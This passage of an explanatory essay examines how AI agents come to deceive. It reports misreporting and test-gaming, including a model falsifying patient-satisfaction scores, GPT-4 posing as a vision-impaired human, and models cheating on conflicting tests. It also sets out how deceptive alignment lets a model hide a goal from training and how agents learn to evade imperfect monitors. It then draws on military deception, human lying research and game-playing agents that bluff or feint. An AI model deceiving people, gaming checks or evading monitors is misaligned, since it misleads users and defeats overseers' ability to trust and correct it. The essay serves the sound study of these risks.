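Turner and Tadepalli show that an agent's decision-making only has to be retargetable, not optimal. Retargetable roughly means that changing the agent's settings can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. Even an agent that chooses outcomes at random qualifies, but one that always makes the same choice does not. If training made an agent tell the truth whatever else it wanted, changing its goals would not change its reports, and we could not use this kind of counting to judge whether it lies.

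### Reward can build the habit

An agent can learn to mislead without any concept of deception. In a common form of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, actions that earn more reward become more likely. Suppose the bidding agent promises three weeks with probability *p* and five weeks otherwise. The average push towards promising three weeks is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)(0.5 − 0.2),

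where the last bracket is the difference in how often the two promises win. If *p* is zero there is no push, because an agent that never makes the false promise never discovers that it pays. The expression is about 0.003 when *p* is 0.01 and 0.075 when *p* is 0.5, so the push becomes about 25 times stronger as the habit takes hold. Nothing in the formula refers to what buyers believe.

Language models probably begin reward training with some tendency to deceive, because they first learn from human writing. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Communications of the ACM in 2025 that models tend to reflect human behaviour, including deception, because their training teaches them to imitate or please people. A model that has learned from enough sales pitches may occasionally overpromise before anyone rewards it for doing so.

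*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) provides evidence that reward can strengthen deceptive behaviour once it appears. The researchers used reinforcement learning to make language models more persuasive. When the reward depended only on the outcome, misaligned behaviour increased substantially. This reward favoured strategies that shifted beliefs further, acceptable or not. Some of the models' fabrications were deceptive, but others were hallucinations.

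An agent may also mislead without any sign that it considered whether it should. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the language model Qwen3.6-27B had an incentive to meet a target for patient satisfaction. It changed scores of 80–84 to 90–93, and its written reasoning never mentioned any rule against fabricating data. When its instructions required it to meet the target, the same model reported the shortfall honestly. The paper explains that an explicit demand often makes the conflict easier to notice. A single case can't show where the behaviour came from, and written reasoning may leave things out.

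An agent that tries misleading others learns to keep doing it only if it brings more reward than the honest alternatives the agent also tries. A reward that checks whether claims are true can prevent this, and so can better honest alternatives. In the persuasion experiments, combining explicit guidance on strategy, a stronger starting point and a reward that took account of how the model persuaded people improved both its alignment and its persuasiveness. The misleading strategies that the simpler training had reinforced were evidently not the most effective available.

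Penalties are less dependable if the agent can learn to avoid them. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If a violation still earns more on average after penalties, training can favour it, and more training can make the agent better at evading the monitor. The bidding agent, for example, might learn to promise three weeks only to buyers who rarely complain.

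### A model can reason its way to a lie

A model that can plan may deceive without having practised deception. Park and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-4, needing to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs, got a person to solve it by pretending to be a human with a vision impairment. To deceive this way, a model needs a goal, some idea of what the target believes, and the ability to work out how a false belief would help. A firm enough rule against lying would block the plan even if the model could see that it would work.

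*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers how a model might deceive its own training process. The model might learn a goal that differs from the one its training rewards, and also learn that training will change it if it performs badly. It would then have a reason to behave as its trainers want until it was no longer at risk of being modified. The paper calls this deceptive alignment.

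Their example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but it wants to reach corner B as often as possible over five trials. Training can modify the robot only during the first two trials. If it goes to B on the first trial, training changes its goal to A and it reaches B only once. If it pretends to want A and goes there on both training trials, it keeps its goal and reaches B on the remaining three. If training covered four of the five trials, pretending would get it to B only once, the same as going to B on the first trial.

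The robot will pretend only if it cares about later trials, knows roughly what its training rewards, and expects the threat of modification to end. If it cared only about the current trial, or didn't know that training was selecting for A, it would go straight to B and training would correct it. If it expected training to continue forever, it would gain nothing by waiting.

Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis speculative and distinguish whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely. They don't know what kinds of training would give a model a goal that extends beyond the current trial. A model could hardly discover by trial and error that training will end, so it would have to infer this or already suspect it. Looking for chances to pursue a hidden goal also uses computation that an honest model could spend on its task, although this loss may be small when the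 task is complex. Training might also correct the goal before the model understood enough to protect it.

Baum argues that training can also favour motivated reasoning, where a model reasons towards a preferred conclusion, even if nobody scores the reasoning. Suppose a model sometimes decides that a convenient claim "isn't really a lie" and makes it, and sometimes admits a problem instead. If making the claim gets more reward, training can reinforce the excuse along with the claim.

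*Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents balance honesty, confidentiality and getting a task done, found this kind of motivated reasoning. In one example, Alice and Carol have each privately refused to work with Bob, who can work on only one of the tasks. The agent recognises that a statement is false, then concludes that "it's not a lie". About half of the runs in which agents misdirected someone ended in motivated reasoning. The study shows that agents make such excuses, but they could have learned to do so from human writing rather than from reward.

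Clearer instructions can sometimes stop the behaviour. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents a specification and a test that contradicted it. Five of the seven models cheated to satisfy the test, in 88 per cent of their combined episodes. After the researchers added a sentence stating which had priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes, and in all but one the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. The models seem to have cheated because of how they interpreted unclear instructions, rather than because they were determined to pass the test. But this was cheating rather than deception, and designers can clarify only the conflicts they foresee.

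### Bengio's version and the objections

In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio uses a similar argument to explain recent incidents in which AI agents cheated on tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated on goals nobody had given them. He suggests predicting what more capable agents will do by asking what a rational agent with their goals would do. Training that rewards human approval, for example, can favour flattery, because people sometimes prefer it to the truth.

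Bengio also argues that staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it help with almost any goal. When several agents have overlapping goals, they have a reason to work together and communicate. An overseer who checks one agent's report against another's may therefore be relying on two agents that benefit from the same lie. Bengio presents his explanations as hypotheses and says that different training and effective governance could change the outcome.

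The November 2025 survey *AI Deception* makes the much stronger claim that sufficiently capable systems with an incentive to deceive "inevitably" do so when external conditions trigger it. It adds that removing deception would damage a model's core intelligence. The general argument doesn't support either claim, because training won't necessarily find or keep every useful lie. The persuasion experiments also suggest that honesty need not make a model less capable, at least at persuasion.

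One response to the argument is to train models directly to be honest, as developers already try to do. Baum replies that agents may learn to distinguish honesty training from training on tasks, and follow the rules only in situations that resemble honesty training. An agent might then correctly explain why it is wrong to promise false delivery dates, but still promise them when bidding.

A deeper objection is that reward need not become a model's goal. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward changes a network during training but doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward in new situations. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI developed a test for this. They teach a model that its grader prefers one thing while users want, or the law requires, another, and then check which it tries to satisfy. Repeating the test at different stages of reinforcement learning shows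 whether further training makes the model favour the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate their result on Olmo 3, an openly documented language model, and did not find the effect.

A model that doesn't pursue reward for its own sake could still have learned particular misleading habits from reward. The bidding agent, for example, can learn to promise three weeks without caring about reward. But we have less reason to expect such a model to invent a new lie whenever one would score well.

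## What research on war and on everyday lying shows

Military staffs plan deceptions against opponents who expect tricks, and some of their records eventually become public. These records show how a planned deception works from start to finish. Everyday lies rarely leave records, so psychologists and economists mostly study them in the laboratory, where they measure how well people spot lies and how often people tell the truth when lying would benefit them.

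### Hiding the real and showing the false

Besides studying war and stage magic, Whaley consulted con artists, poker players, counterespionage officers and football quarterbacks. He argued that every deception hides something real and shows something false, and he identified three ways of doing each. Two works describe operations that illustrate all six: *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study that researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School wrote for the CIA, and *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025), a report for the think tank New America.

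| Form | What it does | Example from war | What the bidding agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking (hiding) | Makes the real thing hard to notice | Ukrainian gunners fire from under camouflage nets | Leave the factory's backlog out of the bid |
| Repackaging (hiding) | Makes it look like something else | In 1941 Germany presents its build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise for invading Britain | Call a late delivery a "phased" one |
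| Dazzling (hiding) | Leaves it in view but confuses the observer | In 1944 the Allies threaten landings from Scandinavia to the eastern Mediterranean | Bury the date among a dozen conditional timetables |
| Mimicking (showing) | Copies something real | Ukrainian drones drop speakers that play soldiers' voices | Imitate the bids of a rival known for punctuality |
| Inventing (showing) | Creates something that doesn't exist | The Allies simulate an army in south-east England | Cite a second production line |
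| Decoying (showing) | Draws attention elsewhere | In 1943 the British convince German air defences that bombers bound for Peenemünde are heading for Berlin | Offer a discount so that the buyer forgets to ask about dates |

Combining one way of hiding with one way of showing gives nine kinds of deception, and Whaley fit every magic trick on a long list into one of them. The National Research Council cautioned that other judges might not sort the tricks the same way. The table suggests that they might well disagree, since the threatened landings of 1944 fit more than one category. They were inventions that confused the Germans and drew attention away from Normandy.

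### Confusing the target or convincing it

Daniel and colleagues sort deceptions by their effect on the target. Some add ambiguity, so that the target doesn't know what to believe. Others reduce ambiguity by making one wrong answer look attractive.

Suppose a defender has 60 divisions to guard three beaches and distributes them in proportion to how likely it thinks a landing is at each. At first it is 50 per cent sure of the correct beach and posts 30 divisions there. A deception that makes all three beaches look equally likely reduces this to 20. A deception that makes the defender 80 per cent sure of one wrong beach, with the remaining 20 per cent split evenly between the other two, reduces it to 6.

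A deceiver gains more by misleading the target than by confusing it, but misleading is harder because prudent commanders rarely prepare for only one possibility. When the target hesitates, an attempt to mislead it tends only to confuse it.

Definitions of deception that require a false belief don't fit confusion well. A defender who thinks all three beaches are equally likely is worse informed than before, but doesn't believe anything false. The measure in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* would still count this as deception, because the probability the defender gives to the truth has fallen from 50 to 33 per cent.

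The deception before Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941 was unusually close to pure misdirection. Stalin expected Hitler to issue an ultimatum before attacking, as he had with Czechoslovakia and Poland. This expectation seems to have spread through international rumour without any German plan, and Hitler then reinforced it. Dozens of clues to the real plan reached the Soviets, but Stalin apparently dismissed them as Allied provocation, and they may even have strengthened his mistaken expectation.

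### The deception before the Normandy landings

In 1944 the Allies planned to land in Normandy and wanted German forces to stay further north in the Pas-de-Calais, the part of France closest to England. Operation Fortitude South was meant to convince the Germans that the main invasion would come there and, once the landings had begun, that Normandy was a diversion.

A similar attempt in 1943 had failed. The Allies simulated an invasion of France to draw the German air force into costly battles, but German intelligence judged that Britain didn't have enough troops to invade, and the aircraft stayed away. Daniel and colleagues think the British learned from this that a target has to believe the deceiver could carry out the threat. For Fortitude, the Allies had 35 to 40 divisions available and portrayed a force twice as large.

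Their most important channel was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who the Germans believed was spying for them in Britain. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, he and his British case officer invented 27 sub-agents with full life stories. They built German trust partly by telling the truth. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in 1942, Pujol wrote a letter reporting that a convoy had left Scotland in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter was postmarked before the landings but arrived too late to be of use. His German controllers apologised for the delay and called his reports magnificent.

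The Germans received the message in small pieces that they had to fit together themselves. Pujol's network exchanged more than 500 radio messages with Madrid between January 1944 and the landings. English Heritage's *D-Day's Bodyguard* describes how the Allies also placed dummy landing craft made of scaffolding, wood and canvas in harbours around Dover. Signallers in tunnels under Dover Castle worked round the clock sending coded radio messages for an American army group that did not exist, without knowing their contents. The Allies presented General Patton as the group's commander because the Germans feared him more than any other American field commander.

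The Allies wanted Hitler to believe that they would attack Calais, which he had long thought the most likely target. On 9 June, three days after the landings, Pujol reported that Patton's army had not moved and that Normandy was a diversion. In August, the Germans still believed that this army existed.

MI5 reports that the Germans kept 19 infantry and two armoured divisions in the Pas-de-Calais throughout July and August. Field Marshal von Rundstedt overruled Rommel's proposal to send divisions from there to Normandy.

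The Allies could follow much of this as it happened because they were reading coded German messages. They had expected the story to collapse once the Germans saw the size of the Normandy landings. When it didn't, they kept it going for nearly two months. John Bevan, who ran British deception, credited the codebreakers with making it possible to sustain the more complicated stories.

Historians disagree about how much difference the deception made. Barbier argues in *D-Day Deception* that other factors contributed at least as much to the victory and that the landings could have succeeded without it. HistoryNet, citing her book, doubts that Pujol's reports kept the German 15th Army at Calais. R. F. Hesketh, who helped to run Fortitude, was also wary of claiming too much, and in his own report he recalled Aesop's fly, which sat on a chariot's axle and took credit for the dust the chariot raised.

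There is strong evidence that the Germans received the story and believed it. It is much less certain that the story changed where they put their divisions, because they already expected an attack at Calais. Daniel and colleagues recognise this as a general problem. The deceptions that seem most common build on what the target already thinks, and it is hardest to show that these had an effect.

The invasion of Sicily in 1943 is easier to judge, because the Germans had at first guessed the target correctly. The British dressed a corpse as a courier and planted false plans on it that pointed to an attack on Sardinia. Hitler initialled the intelligence report on these papers and immediately changed his orders.

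A deceiver can also create an expectation slowly. In early 1942 the Germans gradually increased their jamming of British coastal radar until the operators thought heavy jamming was normal. Two German warships then sailed through the English Channel undetected.

### What the historical record leaves out

Daniel and colleagues conclude that deception almost always gives the deceiver some advantage. They reason that the target is looking for clues and has to spend time on any plausible threat, while a deceiver whose signals go unnoticed is probably no worse off than before. This is plausible for an army already at war, but a company that loses a customer over a false delivery date is clearly worse off.

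Their conclusion also rests on the cases that historians know about. Suppose armies attempt 100 deceptions and half of them work. If historians learn of 80 per cent of the successes but only 20 per cent of the failures, they will count 40 successes and 10 failures, and the success rate will look like 80 per cent rather than 50. A failed deception may leave few traces because the enemy never reacted to it. Historians also miss some successes, because the victim never found out or governments kept the files closed. In this example, the missing successes and failures together make deception look rarer than it was, but not less successful.

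Estimates of how often battles involve deception also depend on how researchers choose the battles. A list that starts from famous surprises will contain a lot of deception. Skeffington, in *Military Deception in Focus*, instead drew a random sample of 40 battles and found deception in 30 to 53 per cent of them, compared with earlier estimates of more than 80 per cent. In a sample this small, chance could easily move the figure by 15 percentage points in either direction, but it would still be well below 80 per cent. Random sampling cannot recover deceptions that nobody recorded.

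Trained analysts can badly misjudge the intelligence they receive. The 1980 study includes ten cases in which one side obtained what looked like a spectacular leak of enemy plans. Five of the leaks were genuine and five were plants. The recipients believed all five plants and dismissed four of the five genuine leaks as too good to be true. They judged only one case correctly, while random guessing would have averaged five. Ten cases can't establish a rate, and these were chosen because they were memorable, but they do show that suspicion alone doesn't protect a target, who still has to work out which stories are false.

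### Cheap sensors and robots in Ukraine

Fortitude benefited from how little the Germans could see. By 1944 the British controlled the German spy network in Britain, and German air reconnaissance had declined. In the Mediterranean, where independent German agents kept reporting, British deception was less precise and less predictable.

Armies in Ukraine face a more extreme version of the Mediterranean problem. Drones, commercial satellites and phones record the battlefield, and Ryan and Singer find that the spread of cheap sensors and precise weapons has made deception harder. A false army now has to appear real on all of these sensors at once. If each sensor independently has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a decoy, the decoy escapes detection 80 per cent of the time against one sensor but only about 11 per cent of the time against ten.

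Toroi (2024) concludes in *Dissecting Deception Operations* that armies which can no longer hide their forces should concentrate on hiding their intentions. Satellites can photograph tanks near a border but not the decision to attack. American bombers still surprised Iran in June 2025, which Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025) attributes to deception about where and when they would strike.

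Autonomous machines also let people carry out a deception without being near the target. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian drones dropped speakers behind Russian lines to suggest that soldiers were there. Dozens of unmanned ground vehicles then attacked where the Russians weren't expecting them, clearing mines and firing machine guns while more drones flew overhead. They took a section of trench without any Ukrainian soldier crossing the line. Humans planned the deception, so the attack isn't an example of machines learning to deceive.

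Ryan and Singer add that the target of deception may now be a machine. If software decides which of a thousand drone images an officer sees, a deceiver may need to fool only the software. Under American doctrine, however, planners should aim to influence the commander's decision and treat the enemy's sensors as a means of doing so.

### People are poor judges of lies

Unlike intelligence services, most people in conversation don't look for deception, and they detect it poorly even when an experimenter asks them to look for lies. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined results from 206 documents covering 24,483 people who judged statements in real time without training or equipment. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of true statements but only 47 per cent of lies.

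In a second analysis in 2008, which covered 247 samples, the same researchers found almost no difference between judges in their ability to detect lies, after allowing for chance. Speakers differed much more in how honest they seemed, whether or not they were telling the truth, and this affected the verdict more than who was judging.

Most of these experiments used about as many lies as truths, unlike ordinary life. Suppose one statement in ten is a lie and people judge as they do in the laboratory. Out of 1,000 statements, they would flag 47 of the 100 lies but also 351 of the 900 truths. Almost nine in ten accusations would be wrong. Someone who believed every statement would be right 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for someone trying to spot lies.

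Timothy Levine's *Truth-Default Theory* (2014) holds that people assume others are honest and become suspicious only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie or a claim that contradicts what they know. This habit serves them well because most people are honest most of the time. When Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past day, 60 per cent said none, and about 5 per cent accounted for nearly half of all the lies reported. Because respondents were reporting their own lies, the totals may be too low.

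People usually catch a lie some time after hearing it, from other evidence. For *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Park, Levine and colleagues asked 202 people to recall a lie they had uncovered. They had mostly relied on physical evidence or on what somebody else told them, and it had often taken them days or months. Similarly, a buyer who is promised delivery in three weeks will probably learn little from the wording of the bid, but will eventually see whether the delivery arrives on time.

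Laboratory experiments may understate how well people detect lies in some settings. The National Research Council notes that the liars in these experiments are inexperienced and usually gain nothing by lying. It also says that much of this research assumes people feel guilty when they break a norm they accept, and that guilt produces physical signs an observer could notice. A student who lies because a researcher asked her to has little reason to feel guilty, so she may show fewer of these signs.

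Buller and Burgoon argued in their 1996 interpersonal deception theory that a judge watching a recording misses much of what happens in a real conversation. The liar watches the listener for signs of doubt and adjusts the story, and a listener who becomes suspicious may show it and so warn the liar. Feedback kept Fortitude going in the same way, but over weeks rather than minutes. DePaulo and two colleagues replied that the theory lists many propositions about such exchanges without really explaining why they should be true. Still, the theory identifies a real limitation of one-shot tests, including tests of AI agents. If an agent sends only one message, the test can't show whether it would change its story when challenged.

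### Many people give up money to stay honest

If lies are hard to detect, people who care only about money should lie often. *Deception* (Gneezy, 2005) tested this with pairs of students. One student, the sender, knew how two options would divide some money between the pair. The other, the receiver, never learned the amounts. The sender told the receiver, truthfully or not, which option would earn the receiver more, and the receiver then chose. About 78 per cent of receivers followed the advice, so lying usually worked. For comparison, other students chose the division themselves, with no need to lie.

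| Sender's gain from the selfish option | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied to get it | Students who picked it when no lie was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

In every case, many people who would have taken the money were unwilling to lie for it. Dividing the third column by the fourth suggests that about 55, 40 and 58 per cent of those who wanted the selfish option were prepared to lie for it. Gneezy concluded that people also weigh how much a lie benefits them and how much it harms the other person. Hurkens and Kartik (2009) questioned this in *Would I Lie to You?*, arguing that the data fit a simpler account, in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the result.

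People can also deceive by telling the truth. In *Deception through Telling the Truth?!*, Sutter (2009) found that some senders told the truth because they expected the receiver not to believe them. Kongming's campfires were likewise a true signal that he expected his enemy to disbelieve.

Concern for the receiver can't explain all of this honesty. Erat and Gneezy (2012), in *White Lies*, offered some senders a lie that would earn both players $10 more, and about 35 per cent still told the truth. In another version, around a third of senders told a lie that cost them $1 and gave the receiver $10.

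Other experiments remove the receiver. In *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2013), people rolled a die in private and reported the result. Reports of one to five paid that number of Swiss francs, and a six paid nothing. If everyone had been honest, about 16.7 per cent of reports would have been sixes, but only 6.4 per cent were. That suggests that about 39 per cent of people would report honestly even when it earned them nothing. About 35 per cent claimed a five, twice the share expected from honest reports. Some people also seem to have lied by claiming a four, even though a five paid more.

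In *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die paid a dollar per spot, people who always told the truth would earn $3.50 on average, people who always reported a six would earn $6, and the people in these experiments would claim about $4.10. Larger stakes made little difference. After testing a range of explanations, Abeler and his co-authors concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

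These are averages over people who behave very differently. Some claim the maximum, and other people's honesty does not protect a buyer who deals with one of them. The experiments also involve modest sums and strangers, so they are weak evidence about someone whose job depends on the sale. They do refute the assumption that an agent able to lie without getting caught will always do so.

### Which of these findings apply to AI agents

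Private information gives AI agents the same advantage it gives people. The bidding agent knows how long the factory's queue is and the buyer doesn't, just as the Allies knew where they would land and the Germans didn't. Human buyers are probably no better at judging an agent's written promise than a stranger's spoken one, and if the agent feels no guilt, they can't detect a lie by looking for signs of it.

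*Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems* (Benke, Papasimeon and Miller, 2021) adapts the method of human deception planners for software agents in military simulations, but does not test the resulting procedure. The agent first works out what its opponent would have to do for the agent to succeed, then what the opponent would have to believe to do that. Next it looks for uncertainties or biases that could produce this belief, acts, and revises the plan as it observes the response. If an honest plan would achieve the goal more efficiently, the agent should choose it instead.

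Software agents have learned to use deception in a simulated computer network. In *Game-Based Testing for Active Cyberdefense and Cyberdeception*, Rowe, Green and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker and a defender on a million games each per experiment. The defender averaged −3,850 when it had no deceptions available and −1,427 when it could use decoy servers and files. When it could only disguise two important files by renaming them, it averaged −4,158, slightly worse than with no deception. The researchers supplied the deceptive moves and set their costs, so the agents learned when to use deceptions that people had designed. They also note that most real cyberattacks are automated and barely examine their targets, which makes them hard to deceive.

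Human restraint is less likely to carry over. We can write a person's choice roughly as a comparison. Lying is worthwhile if

G > m + pL,

where G is the gain, *m* is how much the person minds lying, *p* is the chance of getting caught and L is the loss that follows. The die experiments make *p* practically zero for any individual, and most people still don't claim the maximum, so *m* must often be substantial. An agent that learns only from reward starts with no such cost. A language model may have picked up something similar from human writing or from training in honesty, but experiments on people can't tell us how large it is or whether further training would wear it away.

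Punishment also works differently for people and trained agents. A person caught lying may lose a job or feel ashamed in front of colleagues. For a trained agent, the nearest equivalent to L is lower reward, which affects what the agent learns only if somebody detects the lie and scores it. Lies discovered months later, as many human lies are, may never affect training.

People also carry their reputations with them. Pujol and MI5 spent about two years making him credible, and much of what they sent in that time had to be accurate. A company, by contrast, can replace a distrusted bidding agent overnight and give the new one a different name. Buyers may then distrust every agent without a history, so an honest new agent would also have to spend time earning their trust.

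## Agents trained to win games without conversation

If an agent starts with random behaviour, learns only from its score, and ends up misleading others, it must have learned to do so in training. In several well-known cases, researchers rewarded agents only for winning or surviving, and the agents still misled others. In other experiments, researchers built in an incentive to mislead an observer. These experiments show how well deception can work, but they provide little evidence about whether the agents would have learned it without that incentive.

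### Robots that compete for food

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) put groups of ten simulated robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only from close up. It gained a point for every twentieth of a second at the food and lost one for every twentieth of a second at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light, visible to the other robots, without losing points.

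A robot's genes set the strength of the 30 connections from its sensors to its tracks and light. These genes were random at first. After each round of foraging, the researchers took genes from the best fifth of the population, recombined and mutated them, and built the next generation. They repeated this for 500 generations.

Only eight robots could feed at once, so if all ten reached the food, each could feed at most 80 per cent of the time on average. A robot that revealed the food therefore risked losing feeding time. Whether this affected the spread of its genes depended on how the researchers grouped the robots and selected them for reproduction. They ran each combination of grouping and selection methods 20 times and compared it with colonies whose lights they had disabled.

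| Robots in a colony | Source of the next generation's genes | How robots came to use the light | Colony's score compared with having no lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Best colonies | Near the food in 12 runs, near the poison in 8 | Higher |
| Identical | Best individuals | Near the food or near the poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Near the food or near the poison | Higher |
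| Unrelated | Best individuals | Away from the food | Lower |

The robots misled each other only when they were unrelated and competed as individuals. When they were related, competed as groups, or both, helping a neighbour to eat also helped a robot pass on its own genes, and the lights became honest signals.

In 17 of the 20 runs, the unrelated robots still tended to move towards blue light after 500 generations, even though it now led them away from the food. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction evolved earlier, when the light still indicated where food was. Early robots flashed at random, but those that found the food stayed there, so the area around it was brighter and robots that headed for blue light ate more. Once enough robots were attracted to the light, lighting up elsewhere drew rivals away from the food. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, so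 the deceived robots were still adapting when the experiment ended.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, measured how much the robots' blue lights revealed about the location of food. Their index is 0 if blue light is equally likely to come from any direction relative to the food and 1 if its direction is completely predictable. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, the index peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16, then fell sharply as robots learned to keep their lights off at the food. By the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up there, although 11.2 per cent lit up there more than half the time.

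The robots never completely stopped lighting up at the food, because concealment mattered less as it spread. When few robots light up there, blue light is a poor guide to food and the others respond less to it. A robot that does light up at the food then attracts little competition, so selection against it is weak, and mutation keeps producing more like it. When the researchers cut the mutation rate a hundredfold, robots lit up at the food a third less often. The light was still about as informative as before, because these robots were better at finding food and more of them gathered there.

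Mahon distinguishes deceiving others from keeping them ignorant, and a robot that turns off its light near food only keeps its rivals ignorant. A robot whose light draws rivals to an empty part of the arena does deceive them under the biological definitions, which don't require intent. Intent would be hard to find in these robots, because the controller connects ten inputs directly to three outputs and has nowhere to represent what another robot believes.

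### How poker programs learn to bluff

Poker programs such as Libratus, built by Brown and Sandholm (2017) for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, improve through a method called regret minimisation. Libratus played simulated hands against itself. At each decision, it compared what every available action would have earned with what its current mix of actions earned on average. It added the difference to a running total for each action, called the action's regret, and then chose actions with higher regret more often.

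The betting game from the section on game theory shows how this leads to bluffing. The pot and the bet are each $100, and the bettor has a winning hand a quarter of the time.

1. Both sides start at random. The bettor bets half of its hands, good or bad, so three quarters of its bets are bluffs. Calling wins $200 three times in four and loses $100 the other time, for an average of $125. Folding earns nothing, so the caller starts to call every bet.
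2. Against a caller who never folds, each bluff loses $100, while checking a losing hand costs nothing. The bettor stops bluffing.
3. Now only winning hands bet, and each call loses $100. The regret for not folding builds up over several rounds until the caller begins to fold.
4. Once the caller folds more than half the time, bluffs make money on average. The regret for not bluffing builds up in turn, the bettor bluffs again, and calling becomes worthwhile once more.

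The two sides keep adjusting to each other like this, but their average behaviour over all the rounds settles down. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average provably approaches an equilibrium. Here that means bluffing with one losing hand in six and calling half of all bets, the same rates that the bluffing formula gives. The programmers never have to tell the program to bluff or give it a concept of belief. The calculation uses only payoffs and how often each side takes each action.

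The full game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to go through one by one. Libratus first solved a simplified version that treated similar bets and similar hands alike, then worked out finer details during play. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands, winning an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.)

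Its successor Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm (2019) built for six-player poker, learned its basic strategy in eight days on a single server, at an estimated cost of $144. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. Hernandez (2019) reported that Jason Les, who had played professionally for 15 years, repeatedly fell for its bluffs. Carnegie Mellon University publicised one hand in which a very large bluff succeeded.

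These win rates don't isolate what bluffing contributed. There is indirect evidence that it helped, because self-play tends to discard unprofitable actions. Early in training, Pluribus tried "limping", which means matching the big blind rather than raising or folding. It gradually stopped limping but kept bluffing. It can't have copied its bluffs from human players, since the self-play used no records of human games.

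Pluribus also bluffs without adapting to any particular opponent. Before acting, it works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets don't reveal which one it has, and then plays its actual hand. The planners of Fortitude built on what Hitler already believed, but Pluribus would bluff a timid player and a stubborn one at the same rate. Facebook AI explains that the rate matters because a bluff is worth less the more often a player tries it, while a good chess move stays good however often a player makes it.

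### Feints and hidden pieces

In the video game StarCraft II, players command armies on a map they can only partly see. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the game by imitating human players and then by playing against versions of itself, with winning as the goal. According to Park and colleagues' *AI Deception*, it learned to feint by sending forces to an area it was not going to attack, as a distraction. They say this helped it defeat 99.8 per cent of active human players, but that figure measures AlphaStar's overall strength. Their source for the feints is a press article.

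When AlphaStar's troops advance and turn back, the move could be a feint or an abandoned attack. Ward and colleagues' test of intention could distinguish the two, because an agent that was only feinting would not send troops to an area if the defenders were certain to move there anyway. AlphaStar may also have learned feints from the human games it imitated, so it is weaker evidence than Pluribus that training to win can produce deception by itself.

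People later learned to beat the StarCraft programs. Brown and Sandholm suggest this may be because the training methods, unlike those for two-player poker, were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. A trick that isn't part of an equilibrium can stop working once opponents have seen enough of it.

The target's beliefs are easier to identify in Stratego, a board game in which each player commands 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat et al., 2022) presents DeepNash, a DeepMind agent that learned the game from self-play alone. Its training repeatedly adjusted the reward for winning to steer play towards an equilibrium. DeepNash won 84 per cent of its online games against expert human players.

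In one game, DeepNash used a scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase a strong enemy piece, which players normally do only with a stronger piece. The opponent lured the scout towards a spy, which can capture the highest-ranking piece but almost nothing else, and lost the spy. The opponent probably took this risk because of a specific false belief about the scout, whereas a poker player who folds may simply be playing the odds. However, we can't tell from a single game how often DeepNash won by misleading its opponents.

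### Rewarding the deception itself

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) gave some agents a bonus for misleading others about which team they were on. In their game, Rescue the General, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and a neutral green one collects wood. Only red can see everyone's team. The soldiers can't talk, so they can judge each other only by how they move and shoot.

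The bonus depends on how an action would change an observer's mind. Suppose a blue soldier thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the soldier in front of it is red, a 20 per cent chance that it is green and a 60 per cent chance that it is blue. The soldier, who is in fact red, walks towards some trees. A red or blue soldier would do this 10 per cent of the time and a green one 60 per cent of the time. The observer should therefore expect to see it with probability

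0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.2.

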